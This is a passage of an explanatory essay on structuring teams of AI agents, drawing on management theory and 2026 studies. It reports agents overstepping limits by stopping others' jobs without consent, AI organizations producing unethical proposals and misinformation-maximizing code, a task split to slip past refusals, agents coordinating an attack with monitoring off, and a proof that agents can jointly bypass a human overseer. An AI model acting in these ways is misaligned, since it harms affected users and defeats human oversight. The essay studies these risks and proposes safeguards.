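| Broadcast | Announced intended roles, then made final choices | 0.510 |
| Shared | All chose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

With 16 agents on three stronger models, the sequential arrangement beat the coordinator by 12% to 14%. Dochkina concludes that designers should stop assigning roles in advance. The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because agents in the sequential arrangement could also read finished work before choosing what to do, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel and could not. A better test of hierarchy would let a coordinator assign roles to agents that take turns and read one another's work. The designer also fixed the order of turns in the sequential arrangement, and the coordinator scored 27% higher than the shared arrangement,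 which gave agents near-total autonomy.

In a third set of experiments, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 hard, research-level mathematics problems to GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of them (roughly 8 problems), a team of four solved 57% (roughly 13), and an organization that worked in phases solved 78% (roughly 18). *The New Science of Managing Agents*, which reports these results, proposes a field called Agent Management Science.

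Agents that collaborate on a proof tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin". Their phased organization explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. The results are good evidence that organization matters, even though the last gain, from 57% to 78%, amounts to about five problems. They are weaker evidence for managers, since a fixed procedure might separate exploration from checking just as well.

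### Whether the best structure depends on the task

These experiments mostly support contingency theory. In the most direct test, Lattimer and colleagues organized the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure depended on the task, and choosing it improved performance by up to 13 percentage points.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* supports contingency theory on whether to use a team at all. Its statistical model used features of the task and the AI model to pick the best of the five arrangements for 87% of configurations that were not used to fit it, compared with 20% by chance. The paper offers little support for the theory on how much to centralize. It reports that the structures ranked much the same across kinds of task, whereas the theory suggests that the ranking should change.

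Ji and colleagues matched each hierarchy to the form of interdependence in the mission, and their large gains fit the theory. But they compared ORCH with systems that also differ from it in other ways. Testing ORCH with a deliberately mismatched hierarchy would show more clearly how much the matching contributes.

The best structure also seems to depend on which model the agents run on. In Dochkina's experiments, letting agents choose their own roles raised their score from 0.574 to 0.594 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but lowered it from 0.574 to 0.519 on the weaker GLM-5. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) varied which agent was accountable for the final product, and the best choice flipped between model families. Their samples were small, but a company that changes models every few months may have to retest its structure each time.

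People may not need to do this testing for long. The management scholar Ethan Mollick used to expect that companies would have to design their agents' organizations carefully. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now considers that a mistake and argues that AI can learn to organize work too. Contingency theory could still be correct, with agents finding the right structure themselves. The wildfire missions suggest that they could not yet do this as well as people. Hierarchies designed by language models improved on the earlier systems by 44%, compared with 64% for human designs.

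### Agents that serve different people

All these experiments gave the agents in a team the same goal, so they test coordination but barely test how teams handle divergent goals. Dochkina's hardest tasks described disputes among a chief executive, lawyers and a finance chief, but the agents working on them were not on opposing sides.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user. In one environment, agents for 4 to 16 researchers ran jobs on a shared overnight budget that was too small for all the jobs. The paper compared these teams with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests, and scored each setup by the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result. Teams whose agents could message one another scored 30% with Claude Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinators scored 64% and 32%. Larger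 teams often stalled. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

A single coordinator avoids conflict between agents by taking on everyone's goals itself, but people may not want to give their private requests to an agent that also serves their rivals. The researchers therefore also tried keeping a separate agent for each user and adding a team lead with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead had the tools to change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every group size. With instructions to rank jobs by value, every version also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users.

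The advisory leads are the more interesting result, since the other agents evidently followed advice they were free to ignore. The lead may have helped mainly by telling them which jobs came first. Results from a second environment also suggest this. Four users' agents each wanted to merge a code change before a deadline, but there was only time for some of the changes. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. Both models reached 97% when the team knew the release manager's priorities and had a lead that announced which change to drop. But Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities and no lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents once they were also told to drop the last change.

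A written priority order takes far less effort than a manager. Written rules also worked in a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments. Instructions that included never sending an urgent patient away without a same-day visit raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for teams with a coordinator. Someone still needs the authority to set the priorities, because the user whose code change comes last gets nothing.

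These users' requests competed only mildly and left room for compromise. An agent with a stronger reason to resist, such as the one instructed to cover up an attack in Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenario, might ignore an advisory lead completely.

### Authority that software enforces

Software can enforce a decision without the subordinate's consent, whereas a human manager's order takes effect only if the employee follows it. A repository can reject a merge from an agent that lacks the required permission. An agent with a spending cap cannot start another job once it reaches the cap. An operator can also stop an agent's process in the middle of a task. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated release, requiring the security agent's approval for every merge would have kept the malicious package from shipping.

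Many orchestrators have less authority than their title suggests because they can only send messages. Chen and colleagues found that naming an accountable agent changed the result only when the final product passed through that agent. OneManCompany builds its checks into the system, so agents can reach their tasks, memory and messages only through fixed interfaces they cannot bypass. A human chief executive also approves each new agent. Chen and colleagues similarly keep the credentials for outside AI services in a part of the system that agents cannot reach.

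Without such limits, agents can exercise authority that nobody gave them. In the shared-budget environment, any agent could stop another user's jobs. Paliskara and colleagues report that agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank others' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so some takeovers may have been good for the group, even though the affected users hadn't agreed to them. Giving only the lead the power to stop jobs would let the company choose who makes these decisions and on what grounds.

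Permissions cover only the actions that a designer thought to restrict. A cost agent that cannot change the scanning rule might instead cut the scanner's memory until it processes only one file in ten. Permissions also can't make an agent do careful work or report honestly. Very tight permissions bring back the original bottleneck, because every refused action becomes another exception for the boss to decide.

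### When the orchestrator is wrong

Centralizing authority makes mistakes at the top more harmful. If the feature agent misunderstands the purpose of a release, it spoils one feature, but an orchestrator with the same misunderstanding writes it into every assignment. The better the other agents are at following instructions, the more thoroughly they act on the error. Enforced permissions may prevent an agent that notices the error from correcting it. Agents running on the same model as the orchestrator may not notice it, because copies of a model often make the same mistakes.

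A weak orchestrator may hurt a centralized team less than weak workers do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* mixed stronger and weaker models in centralized teams on the benchmark for finding information online. Teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers.

A misaligned orchestrator is more worrying. One that had learned to reduce the reported computing bill regardless of the consequences could tell the cost agent to cut scanning, then hide the cut from the security agent and omit it from the final report. Every other agent might do its job properly and still contribute to the harm. The experiments on structure measured how well orchestrators perform when trying to do the task, so they do not show how likely this behavior is or how often other agents would catch it.

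Companies can undo an AI orchestrator's mistakes more easily than a human manager's in one respect, because agents can, as Lattimer and colleagues note, return to an earlier state and try an alternative. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and resetting the agents does not recall a product that customers already use.

A company can also divide the authority. The orchestrator might assign work and set priorities but have no power to change security settings or approve its own release, while the security agent holds a veto and a person can stop the whole process. This limits the damage one bad orchestrator can do, but the orchestrator can no longer settle every dispute. Disputes over the veto would go to a person, who can handle only so many in a day.

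## Dividing the task and reviewing the parts

An orchestrator that splits a release into assignments also influences what each agent focuses on. If the orchestrator leaves a concern out of an assignment, a later step has to reintroduce it. Companies often rely on reviewers to do this.

James March and Herbert Simon described the human version of the problem in their 1958 book *Organizations*. A firm breaks its overall goal into sub-goals and assigns one to each department, and people come to see the whole firm through their department's sub-goal. March and Simon thought this habit grew stronger because people notice what fits their existing concerns, they mostly discuss those concerns with colleagues in the same department, and the division of labor determines what information reaches them.

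In the same year, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a case about a steel firm and asked which problem its new president should deal with first. They told the executives to consider the company as a whole. Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17. The group was small, and James Walsh found less support for the idea in a larger study in 1988.

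All the executives had read the same case, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. An AI agent may likewise read a full assignment and still ignore part of it because its role directs its attention elsewhere.

### Organizations compared with single agents

In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when they divide a task in which profit conflicts with ethics. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025. All the agents in an organization shared a goal, so any divergence had to come from how they divided the work.

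One kind of organization was a consultancy that wrote proposals for business clients. Its agents were managers, specialists and interns who communicated by email, and a communication director who wrote the final proposal. Its ten scenarios came from major enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers included poorer households that kept refinancing. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and was told to simulate the consultants' deliberations before writing its report.

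Seven language models from different providers graded every proposal from 1 to 7 on business effectiveness and on ethics. The business criteria included cost savings, originality and specificity. The eight ethics criteria were adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and included privacy and freedom from discrimination. The business criteria penalized proposals that replaced the client's problem with an easier or more ethical one, so some of the tradeoff between business and ethics came from the scoring itself.

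The other organization was a software team. A project manager agent split the requirements into tickets for coding agents, which worked on shared files and had to get another coder's approval for their work. The team had two tasks:

- **News recommendation.** The team built a system to pick the 50 articles that would attract the most views while keeping misinformation below 5%. The researchers had given false articles higher expected view counts.
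- **Intensive care.** The team built a system to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depended on the share of sepsis cases that the system missed.

On both tasks, the researchers calculated scores directly from the results, so they did not need a model to judge what was ethical.

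On average, the Opus 4.1 organizations did better at business and worse on ethics than single agents. The difference was large in the bank scenario. The researchers' summary, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial health programs, while the organization proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators.

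Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations for ethics on the seven-point scale. Some of this gap came from refusals, which earned nearly full marks for ethics and were more common among single agents. When Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. Single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 5.75, so the organizations averaged about 3.5.

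Online workers who rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which kind of system had written them, also found the organizations' proposals less ethical. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organizations' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72. They were told to judge what a proposal would do if a company carried it out, so cautious wording earned no credit. Only one person rated each proposal, and the correlation between the human ratings and the models' grades was moderate, at 0.57. The human ratings therefore support the overall difference better than they support any individual score.

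### What changed the gap

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy to find out whether a better structure would help. The versions had 3 to 16 agents and varied in their roles and contacts. Some were hierarchies, some were flat, and others sent everything through a central agent. They also varied in how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

Structure made little difference, though hierarchies and organizations with a central agent scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more. Increasing the share of agents without the harmful instructions raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. These results suggest that changing the structure would do little to solve the problem, although none of the 90 versions let an objecting agent stop the proposal.

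Changing the model made a much larger difference. The researchers repeated the experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how much higher or lower organizations scored than single agents on the same model. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
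| Intensive care | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | No significant change |

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap in the consultancy and intensive care. Anthropic had tested this model for safety as an agent, particularly in email tasks, and the researchers suspect that extra training explains the improvement. In news recommendation, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and organizations by about the same amount, 0.21, so the gap remained. But the Opus 4.5 organizations did somewhat better than the single agents on Opus 4.1. A company choosing between a better model and fewer agents might reasonably pick the better model.

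Averages can also hide bad cases. Opus 4.5 organizations still occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores in two consultancy scenarios, one about election sentiment and one about a car plant.

The gap mostly did not appear with the two OpenAI models. On GPT-4.1, single agents already scored low on ethics, so organizations had less room to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and single agents frequently did better at business than organizations. Neither result shows that an organization of GPT agents is safe. All these models are now old, so the experiments are better evidence of how dividing a task can go wrong than of how often it does today.

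### How the constraint disappears

Shen and colleagues traced some of the bad outcomes to particular steps. In one run of the news task, the full requirements included a limit on misinformation, but the agent writing the evaluation script received no instructions about it and came up with a strategy that maximized misinformation.

Another run shows how a team can write down a constraint and still violate it. The single agent ranked articles by

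engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

so a riskier article fell down the list. The team's documentation also gave reducing misinformation as a goal, but its ranking code used

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

This put the articles most likely to be false at the top. The team's list contained 88% misinformation and drew 4.1 million views, compared with 20% and 2.7 million for the single agent's list. Both lists exceeded the 5% limit on misinformation, which had been loosened to 20% in the team's documentation.

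One agent had written the documentation and another the ranking code. Shen and colleagues say that neither could see the other's work. But the coding agents shared a codebase, so either could presumably have opened the other's file. It seems nobody was assigned to compare the documentation with the code.

Peer review didn't reliably catch conflicts between the agents' work. Before using the strategy that maximized misinformation, the first agent asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the ticket without checking whether the new work contradicted their own. If the author of a test had forgotten the misinformation limit, a system that ignored the limit would pass.

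In the consultancy, some agents did notice the ethical problem and object, but agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, often ignored their emails. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and passed their work to agents that were still willing. The communication director therefore heard mostly from agents that wanted to go ahead.

This makes an organization less likely to refuse than its members are. Suppose five agents would each independently refuse the bank's request half the time. If the willing agents can finish without the rest, the organization refuses only when all five do, which happens 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same choice, so the real effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

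Other objectors stayed in the conversation but softened their objections. When one agent suggested something unethical, others tended to add warnings or compliance language and leave the suggestion in place. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training that makes agents helpful, including toward other agents. In the bank's proposal, the plan for documenting compliance may have started as a warning against going ahead.

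*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar loss in a simulated company, where agents in separate roles dropped a decision to put work on hold. The paper calls the general process "laundering uncertainty" because a doubt can vanish as work passes from one agent to the next.

People can also divide a task to hide its purpose. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces, then gave the pieces to other Claude agents. Each agent might have refused the whole campaign but had little reason to refuse its own piece. The software company's orchestrator can unintentionally withhold the same information by writing a short ticket.

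These cases involve both explanations of sub-goal bias. The agent that wrote the evaluation script lacked information, whereas the consultants had the information in their colleagues' emails but ignored it. The single agent in the consultancy experiment also had a list of specialist roles, yet it nearly always considered ethics. This suggests that roles alone do less harm than assigning each role to a separate agent.

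### Reviewers with opposed aims

Shen and colleagues leave remedies, such as monitor agents and constraints on the whole organization, to future work. The software team in their study had ordinary peer review, but the gap still appeared with Opus 4.1. A more ambitious approach is to give reviewers an aim that conflicts with the producers' aim, as a company does when it hires an outside auditor.

*Artificial organisations* argues for this approach by pointing to human institutions, which don't assume that every member is trustworthy and use structure to limit the harm an untrustworthy one can do. In the paper's document-writing system, one agent drafts text and another checks whether the facts support it. The checker can do its job without sharing the drafter's goal of finishing the document.

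In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) report on a much larger system for financial analysis. They all work at Isotopes AI, which built the system and charges customers to use it, so they have an interest in good results.

The system has more than 50 specialized agents. A planner breaks the user's request into steps and writes success criteria before any work begins. The user has to approve the plan. Other agents then write and run the code, and critics, which run on models from different providers than the code writers do, compare the results with the criteria. The agents that wrote the code cannot approve it, and any critic can veto work in its own area. Rejected work goes back to the team for another attempt, and after repeated rejections the problem goes to the user.

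Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined 522 sessions with customers, and in 130 of them the work passed on the first attempt. Critics for code and charts sent work back in the other 392. The agents then fixed 344 of those, 337 of them through the code critic. A final critic resolved seven of the remaining 48 sessions, and users rejected the work in the other 41, or 7.9% of the total. In the sessions that needed more than one attempt, the extra attempts used 38.6% of the credits charged to customers and 21.8% of the processing time.

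It is hard to tell from these figures how many real errors the critics caught. The reported 75% error rate before review is the share of sessions in which critics intervened, and nobody measured how often they rejected good work. A session counted as a success if the user did not reject the result, but users can miss a wrong number too.

The paper also multiplies the failure rates of successive stages and notes that the answer matches the observed 7.9%. This is true by construction, because

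392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522.

The match would hold however similar the critics' blind spots were, so it gives no support to the idea that they fail independently.

In a smaller experiment with a known correct answer, the task was to compare nine invoices with a company's expense records and find a $40 discrepancy. The full system found it in 18 of 20 trials, and a single agent found it in 6 of 10. With so few trials, chance could plausibly explain the difference. Besides adding review, the full system used several models and could retry failed steps, which could also explain the difference.

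In five trials, the single agent found the right answer and was then asked to verify it. It switched to a wrong answer in three of them. Five trials are weak evidence, and because all of them began with a correct answer, checking could only make the results worse. But the result is consistent with the common worry that an agent checking its own work may repeat its original reasoning, or abandon it for no good reason.

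Two other experiments that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite support review in general more strongly. Huang and colleagues inserted errors into agents' responses, then let agents challenge one another and added an inspector. These measures recovered up to 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors. In a study by Naik, requiring two models to agree raised precision from 73.1% to 93.9% on 78 difficult cases. Adding a third model raised it only to 95.6%, so most of the gain came from the second model.

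### When a reviewer adds independent judgment

A useful reviewer has to catch the errors that the producer actually makes. The share of work that still contains an error after review is

P(error) × P(reviewer misses it | error).

A company can easily underestimate how many of an agent's faults a reviewer will miss. A security reviewer might miss only 10% of the faults in a standard test but 60% of the faults that the feature agent tends to introduce, because both agents run on the same model and overlook the same kinds of faults. If 20% of features have a fault, the company would expect 2% of all features to still have one after review, but the actual figure would be 12%.

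Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports from experience that a separate copy of the same AI helps as a reviewer but has systematic limitations. A different model is probably better because its errors are less correlated with the first model's, though far from independent. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, because something in a shared environment may lead many copies of one model astray at the same time.

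A review also depends on what the reviewer reads and when. If the security agent first reads the cost agent's explanation of why scanning one file in ten is enough, it may only check whether the explanation sounds reasonable. It could instead read the original requirements and work out how many uploads need a scan before it sees the cost agent's answer. The security agent also needs access to the system itself. None of the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs checked another's claim against the original source, and a reviewer that reads only summaries could not make that check.

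Success criteria written in advance help for a similar reason. Without them, a reviewer may accept whatever the producer achieved, as happened when the news team's documentation gave the limit on misinformation as 20%. However, criteria fixed at the start also preserve any mistake in the plan. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues found that users often rejected work because the system had misunderstood their request, even though the work was correct under the system's interpretation. Another critic with the same criteria would probably have approved that work too.

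When agents have opposed aims, one instructed to find faults has a reason to keep looking after the tests pass, while one instructed to finish the release does not. In an AI organization, this opposition exists mainly in the instructions, since a critic earns no bonus for rejecting work. The instructions therefore motivate the critic only as far as the model takes on the role, though the critic also has authority through its veto. No experiment here separates the effect of opposed instructions from the effects of the veto, a different model and extra attempts.

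Final decisions can also go to an agent that took no part in the work. When Anthropic had 45 agents search open-source software for vulnerabilities, the agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each submission was valid and new. This stops a group of agents from approving its own findings. However, the experiment compared ways of searching and did not measure the arbiter's effect.

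### Rules for dividing and reviewing work

The most direct remedy for a missing constraint is to write shared constraints into every sub-task. The company could have its ticketing software add "Scan every upload unless the release manager approves an exception" to each assignment, so that the orchestrator cannot omit it. This remedy works by giving agents information and takes almost no effort. Shen and colleagues did not test it. The closest evidence comes from the simulated clinic, where written rules about urgent patients greatly improved the results of Opus 5 teams.

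Some constraints apply only to the finished product. An agent that scores one article at a time cannot tell whether the final list will contain more than 5% misinformation. Three agents might each add a small, acceptable security risk to the upload tool, but the combined risk might be unacceptable. So someone also needs to be responsible for the whole problem. This could be an agent that owns none of the parts and compares the finished product with the original request.

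The evidence for this rule is indirect. Single agents saw the whole task and did better on ethics, but they also did all the work themselves. A manager at the top may not be enough, since the hierarchical consultancies did slightly worse than others. Their communication director wrote the whole proposal but depended on what the other agents sent. An agent responsible for the whole would need to see the parts directly, and nobody has yet shown that adding one makes organizations do as well on ethics as single agents.

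Objections need protection too, because agents under pressure to finish may leave out anyone who disagrees. The company could record every objection and block the release until someone with authority answers it. In the example of five agents that each refuse half the time, letting any one of them stop the work would raise the organization's refusal rate from 3% to 97%. A veto that strong could easily block legitimate work. It would be safer to let an objection pause the release and have the release manager decide, provided objections are rare enough for the manager to handle.

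The team of rivals partially tests this rule, since its critics can veto work and the producers cannot get around them. But those critics mostly caught faulty code, and the experiments did not compare the system with a version that had the same critics but no veto. No one has tested whether a veto would have stopped the bank's proposal.

Protecting objections helps only if some agent objects. In August 2026, OpenAI described how its agents had coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Anderson, one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so, and there is no public evidence that any agent tried to report the attack or stop it. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, so ordinary deployments may differ. Still, copies of one model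 may all stay silent for the same reason, so a company may need at least one reviewer that the group cannot easily influence.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Pausing a release for human judgment also assumes that agents will accept the pause. An agent is *corrigible* if it allows people to oversee and correct it. Researchers study this property with the *off-switch game*, in which an agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should act.

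Suppose an agent is considering a code change that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 40% chance of costing it 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the release manager can tell which case it is, asking is worth 6, because the manager approves the good change and blocks the bad one. More generally, if *U* is the uncertain value of the action,

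E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of asking a person who judges correctly, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone. An agent that aims to satisfy the person's preferences but is uncertain what they are therefore has a reason to defer to the person.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that individually corrigible agents can become collectively incorrigible once they take one another's choices into account.

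For example, suppose two agents serve different product teams, each with a change like the one above, and only one change can go into the release. If both ask the release manager, a coin toss decides whose change the manager considers, so each agent's expected payoff is 3. An agent that waits for the manager while the other merges gets nothing. If both try to merge at once, each has an even chance of getting its change in, and its expected payoff is 1.

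| | Other agent asks | Other agent merges at once |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent asks** | 3 | 0 |
| **This agent merges at once** | 2 | 1 |

An agent working alone would ask the manager before merging, and so would an agent that expects the other to ask. But an agent that expects the other to merge at once does better by merging too. Both can therefore bypass the manager, even though both would be better off if they both asked. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent can improve its own result by changing only its own choice.

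The proof shows that collective incorrigibility is possible, but not how common it is among real agents. Because it is possible, testing each agent's willingness to accept correction is not enough. In the example, the company could fix the problem without changing either agent by having the repository keep the place in the release open until the manager has decided. Neither agent would then gain anything by merging early, and both would have a reason to ask.

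## Shared records and direct communication between agents

Two agents that want the same place in a release can avoid a clash if each can see what the other has already claimed. The simplest links between agents supply this kind of information without a manager. A common plan lists the tasks and their order, and a ticket describes one task and names the agent doing it. A shared repository stores the code and the history of every change. Agents can also post on a forum that everyone reads or message one colleague directly.

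### How a record reveals commitments

An agent's *context* is the text it can consider at one time, including its instructions and what it has read and done so far. Other agents can't read it. If the cost agent decides to cut scanning and doesn't share the decision, the security agent learns about it only after the setting has changed, if at all.

A shared record kept outside the agents' contexts solves this problem. The cost agent writes down what it is about to change and why. The security agent reads the current entries before it starts work, notices the overlap and objects while the scans are still running. The entry stays available after the cost agent has finished or been replaced.

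Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, built a system called DeLM around a shared record. Its agents take tasks from a shared queue, where only one agent can claim each task. They add findings and failed attempts to a log that nobody can edit afterward. In one run, two agents began adjusting the same parts of an optical device. One saw the other's claim, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

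On ten long computing tasks, two DeLM agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 with a shared log succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 82% for a single agent, and took half as long. When Mao and colleagues hid who was working on what, the pair became slower than a single agent. Replacing the log with direct messages removed nearly all of the speed gain. Without a log, an agent that didn't receive a message has nowhere to look up the information. Reading the log accounted for less than 4% of the total cost with Opus 5.5 and 8% to 18% with GPT-6 Astra.

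Records of this kind can support very large groups. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), up to 1,024 agents spent six hours rebuilding existing programs without an orchestrator. Each agent posted a claim, settled any overlap by direct message, did the work and merged it into a shared repository. On pandoc, a program that converts documents, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 agents passed 55%. Larger groups had many more agents computing in the same six hours, so these results are better evidence that shared records can keep a huge group working than that such a group is efficient.

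### Agents with separate requests

The agents in both systems shared a goal. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of coding agents given separate requests by different people. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code had to fit together. In "contradictory" tasks, the obvious ways to meet each request clashed, although a careful solution could satisfy both. For example, one person might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization while another wants an option to reverse the order, and both agents would rewrite the same line.

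The table shows how often the final code satisfied both people when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, the second starting after the first finished | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
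| Two at once, free messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, private inboxes and instructions to agree on each change first | 32% | 77% |
| Two at once, free messages plus the other agent's full request | 56% | 83% |

Being able to communicate helped the agents less than one might expect. They usually discussed the right piece of code, but they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some pairs agreed on a correct design and still failed, for instance because each agent left the merging to the other.

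Sharing the full requests helped much more. In 85% of the conversations about contradictory tasks, agents that knew both requests named one agent as the owner of the disputed code. But Mediratta and colleagues also told these agents to solve both problems together, so part of the improvement may come from the changed goal. The software company could easily do both by posting every agent's instructions where the others can read them and asking each agent to look for a solution that satisfies everyone.

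### When a lack of conflict means silos

In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether groups of agents could share a larger project. Each group of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a common forum and repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams. Another told them which teams to form, such as programmers, artists and play testers, and a third named one agent CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

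The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for people to play, had confusing interfaces and were very hard to learn. The differences between models were more interesting, and Anthropic measured them in two ways.

A *merged change* is one that has become part of the main version of the code. Agents propose changes as pull requests, and the first measure was the share of these that the group had merged by the end. The second measure, *code sharing*, was how much an agent worked on files that others had also written. If an agent wrote a share *p* of a file, its code sharing for that file is 1 − *p*. Its overall score is an average across files that gives more weight to those it mostly wrote:

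Σ*p*(1 − *p*) / Σ*p*.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18. A simple average would give 0.5 and make an agent look collaborative for a small fix to a colleague's file.

Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but they did so by hardly sharing files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also sharing a fair amount of code.

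Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly formed silos, but a company that looked only at merged changes would conclude that they had learned to cooperate. It would need to look at code sharing too. Silos are not always harmful, because agents can safely keep to their own files when their work is only pooled. The experiment doesn't show that sharing code produced a better game, since Sonnet 5's games were poor like the rest.

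Silos are more dangerous when one agent's code relies on another's, because changes to separate files can merge without conflict and still fail together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop's pricing software. One agent speeds up price lookups by keeping copies of recent prices, and adjusts the existing update function to delete outdated copies. Another agent adds a new function that updates many prices at once but doesn't delete the copies. Each change works alone, but together they can show a customer a price of 100 after the shop has cut it to 80.

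Xia and colleagues built tasks of this kind around 12 functions from Django, a widely used web framework. A script changed how a function worked while an agent, unaware of the change, wrote code that used it. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the problem. The message was complete and accurate, but a note written in a hurry by a working agent might not be.

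How often this happens in practice is unclear. In 834 runs based on pairs of real changes to Django, only one such failure occurred, but people had already reviewed those changes and may have removed incompatibilities before the code entered Django's commit history.

### A search for software vulnerabilities

Working apart should matter less when agents are looking for separate things. In Anthropic's vulnerability search, 45 agents examined 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and could choose freely where to look. Anthropic compared them with independent agents, each of which had to search an assigned part of the code.

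With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text that models process), or about 10 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. This comparison favors the group, which could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories. About half of the group's discoveries were outside those directories. Counting only the discoveries inside them, the group found about 5 per million tokens, although its token count still includes searches elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis, which seems reasonable given one long run of each.

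The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. But the group would gain less from combining them, because the independent agents found 21 in total and would add just nine. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the forum and how much from choosing where to search. A better test would let the independent agents choose where to search too.

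### Facts that only one agent knows

In a *hidden-profile* task, the facts everyone in the group knows favor the wrong choice, and the right choice becomes clear only when members combine the facts they hold individually. Psychologists have used such tasks to study groups of people since the 1980s.

Suppose the company's three agents must choose between two suppliers of file storage, and every advantage counts equally. All three agents know that supplier A is cheaper, faster and easier to install, and that supplier B has better customer support. Each agent also knows one more advantage of B. The security agent knows that B scans files on arrival, the cost agent knows that B doesn't charge for deleted files, and the feature agent knows that B works well on phones.

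| | Advantages of A | Advantages of B |
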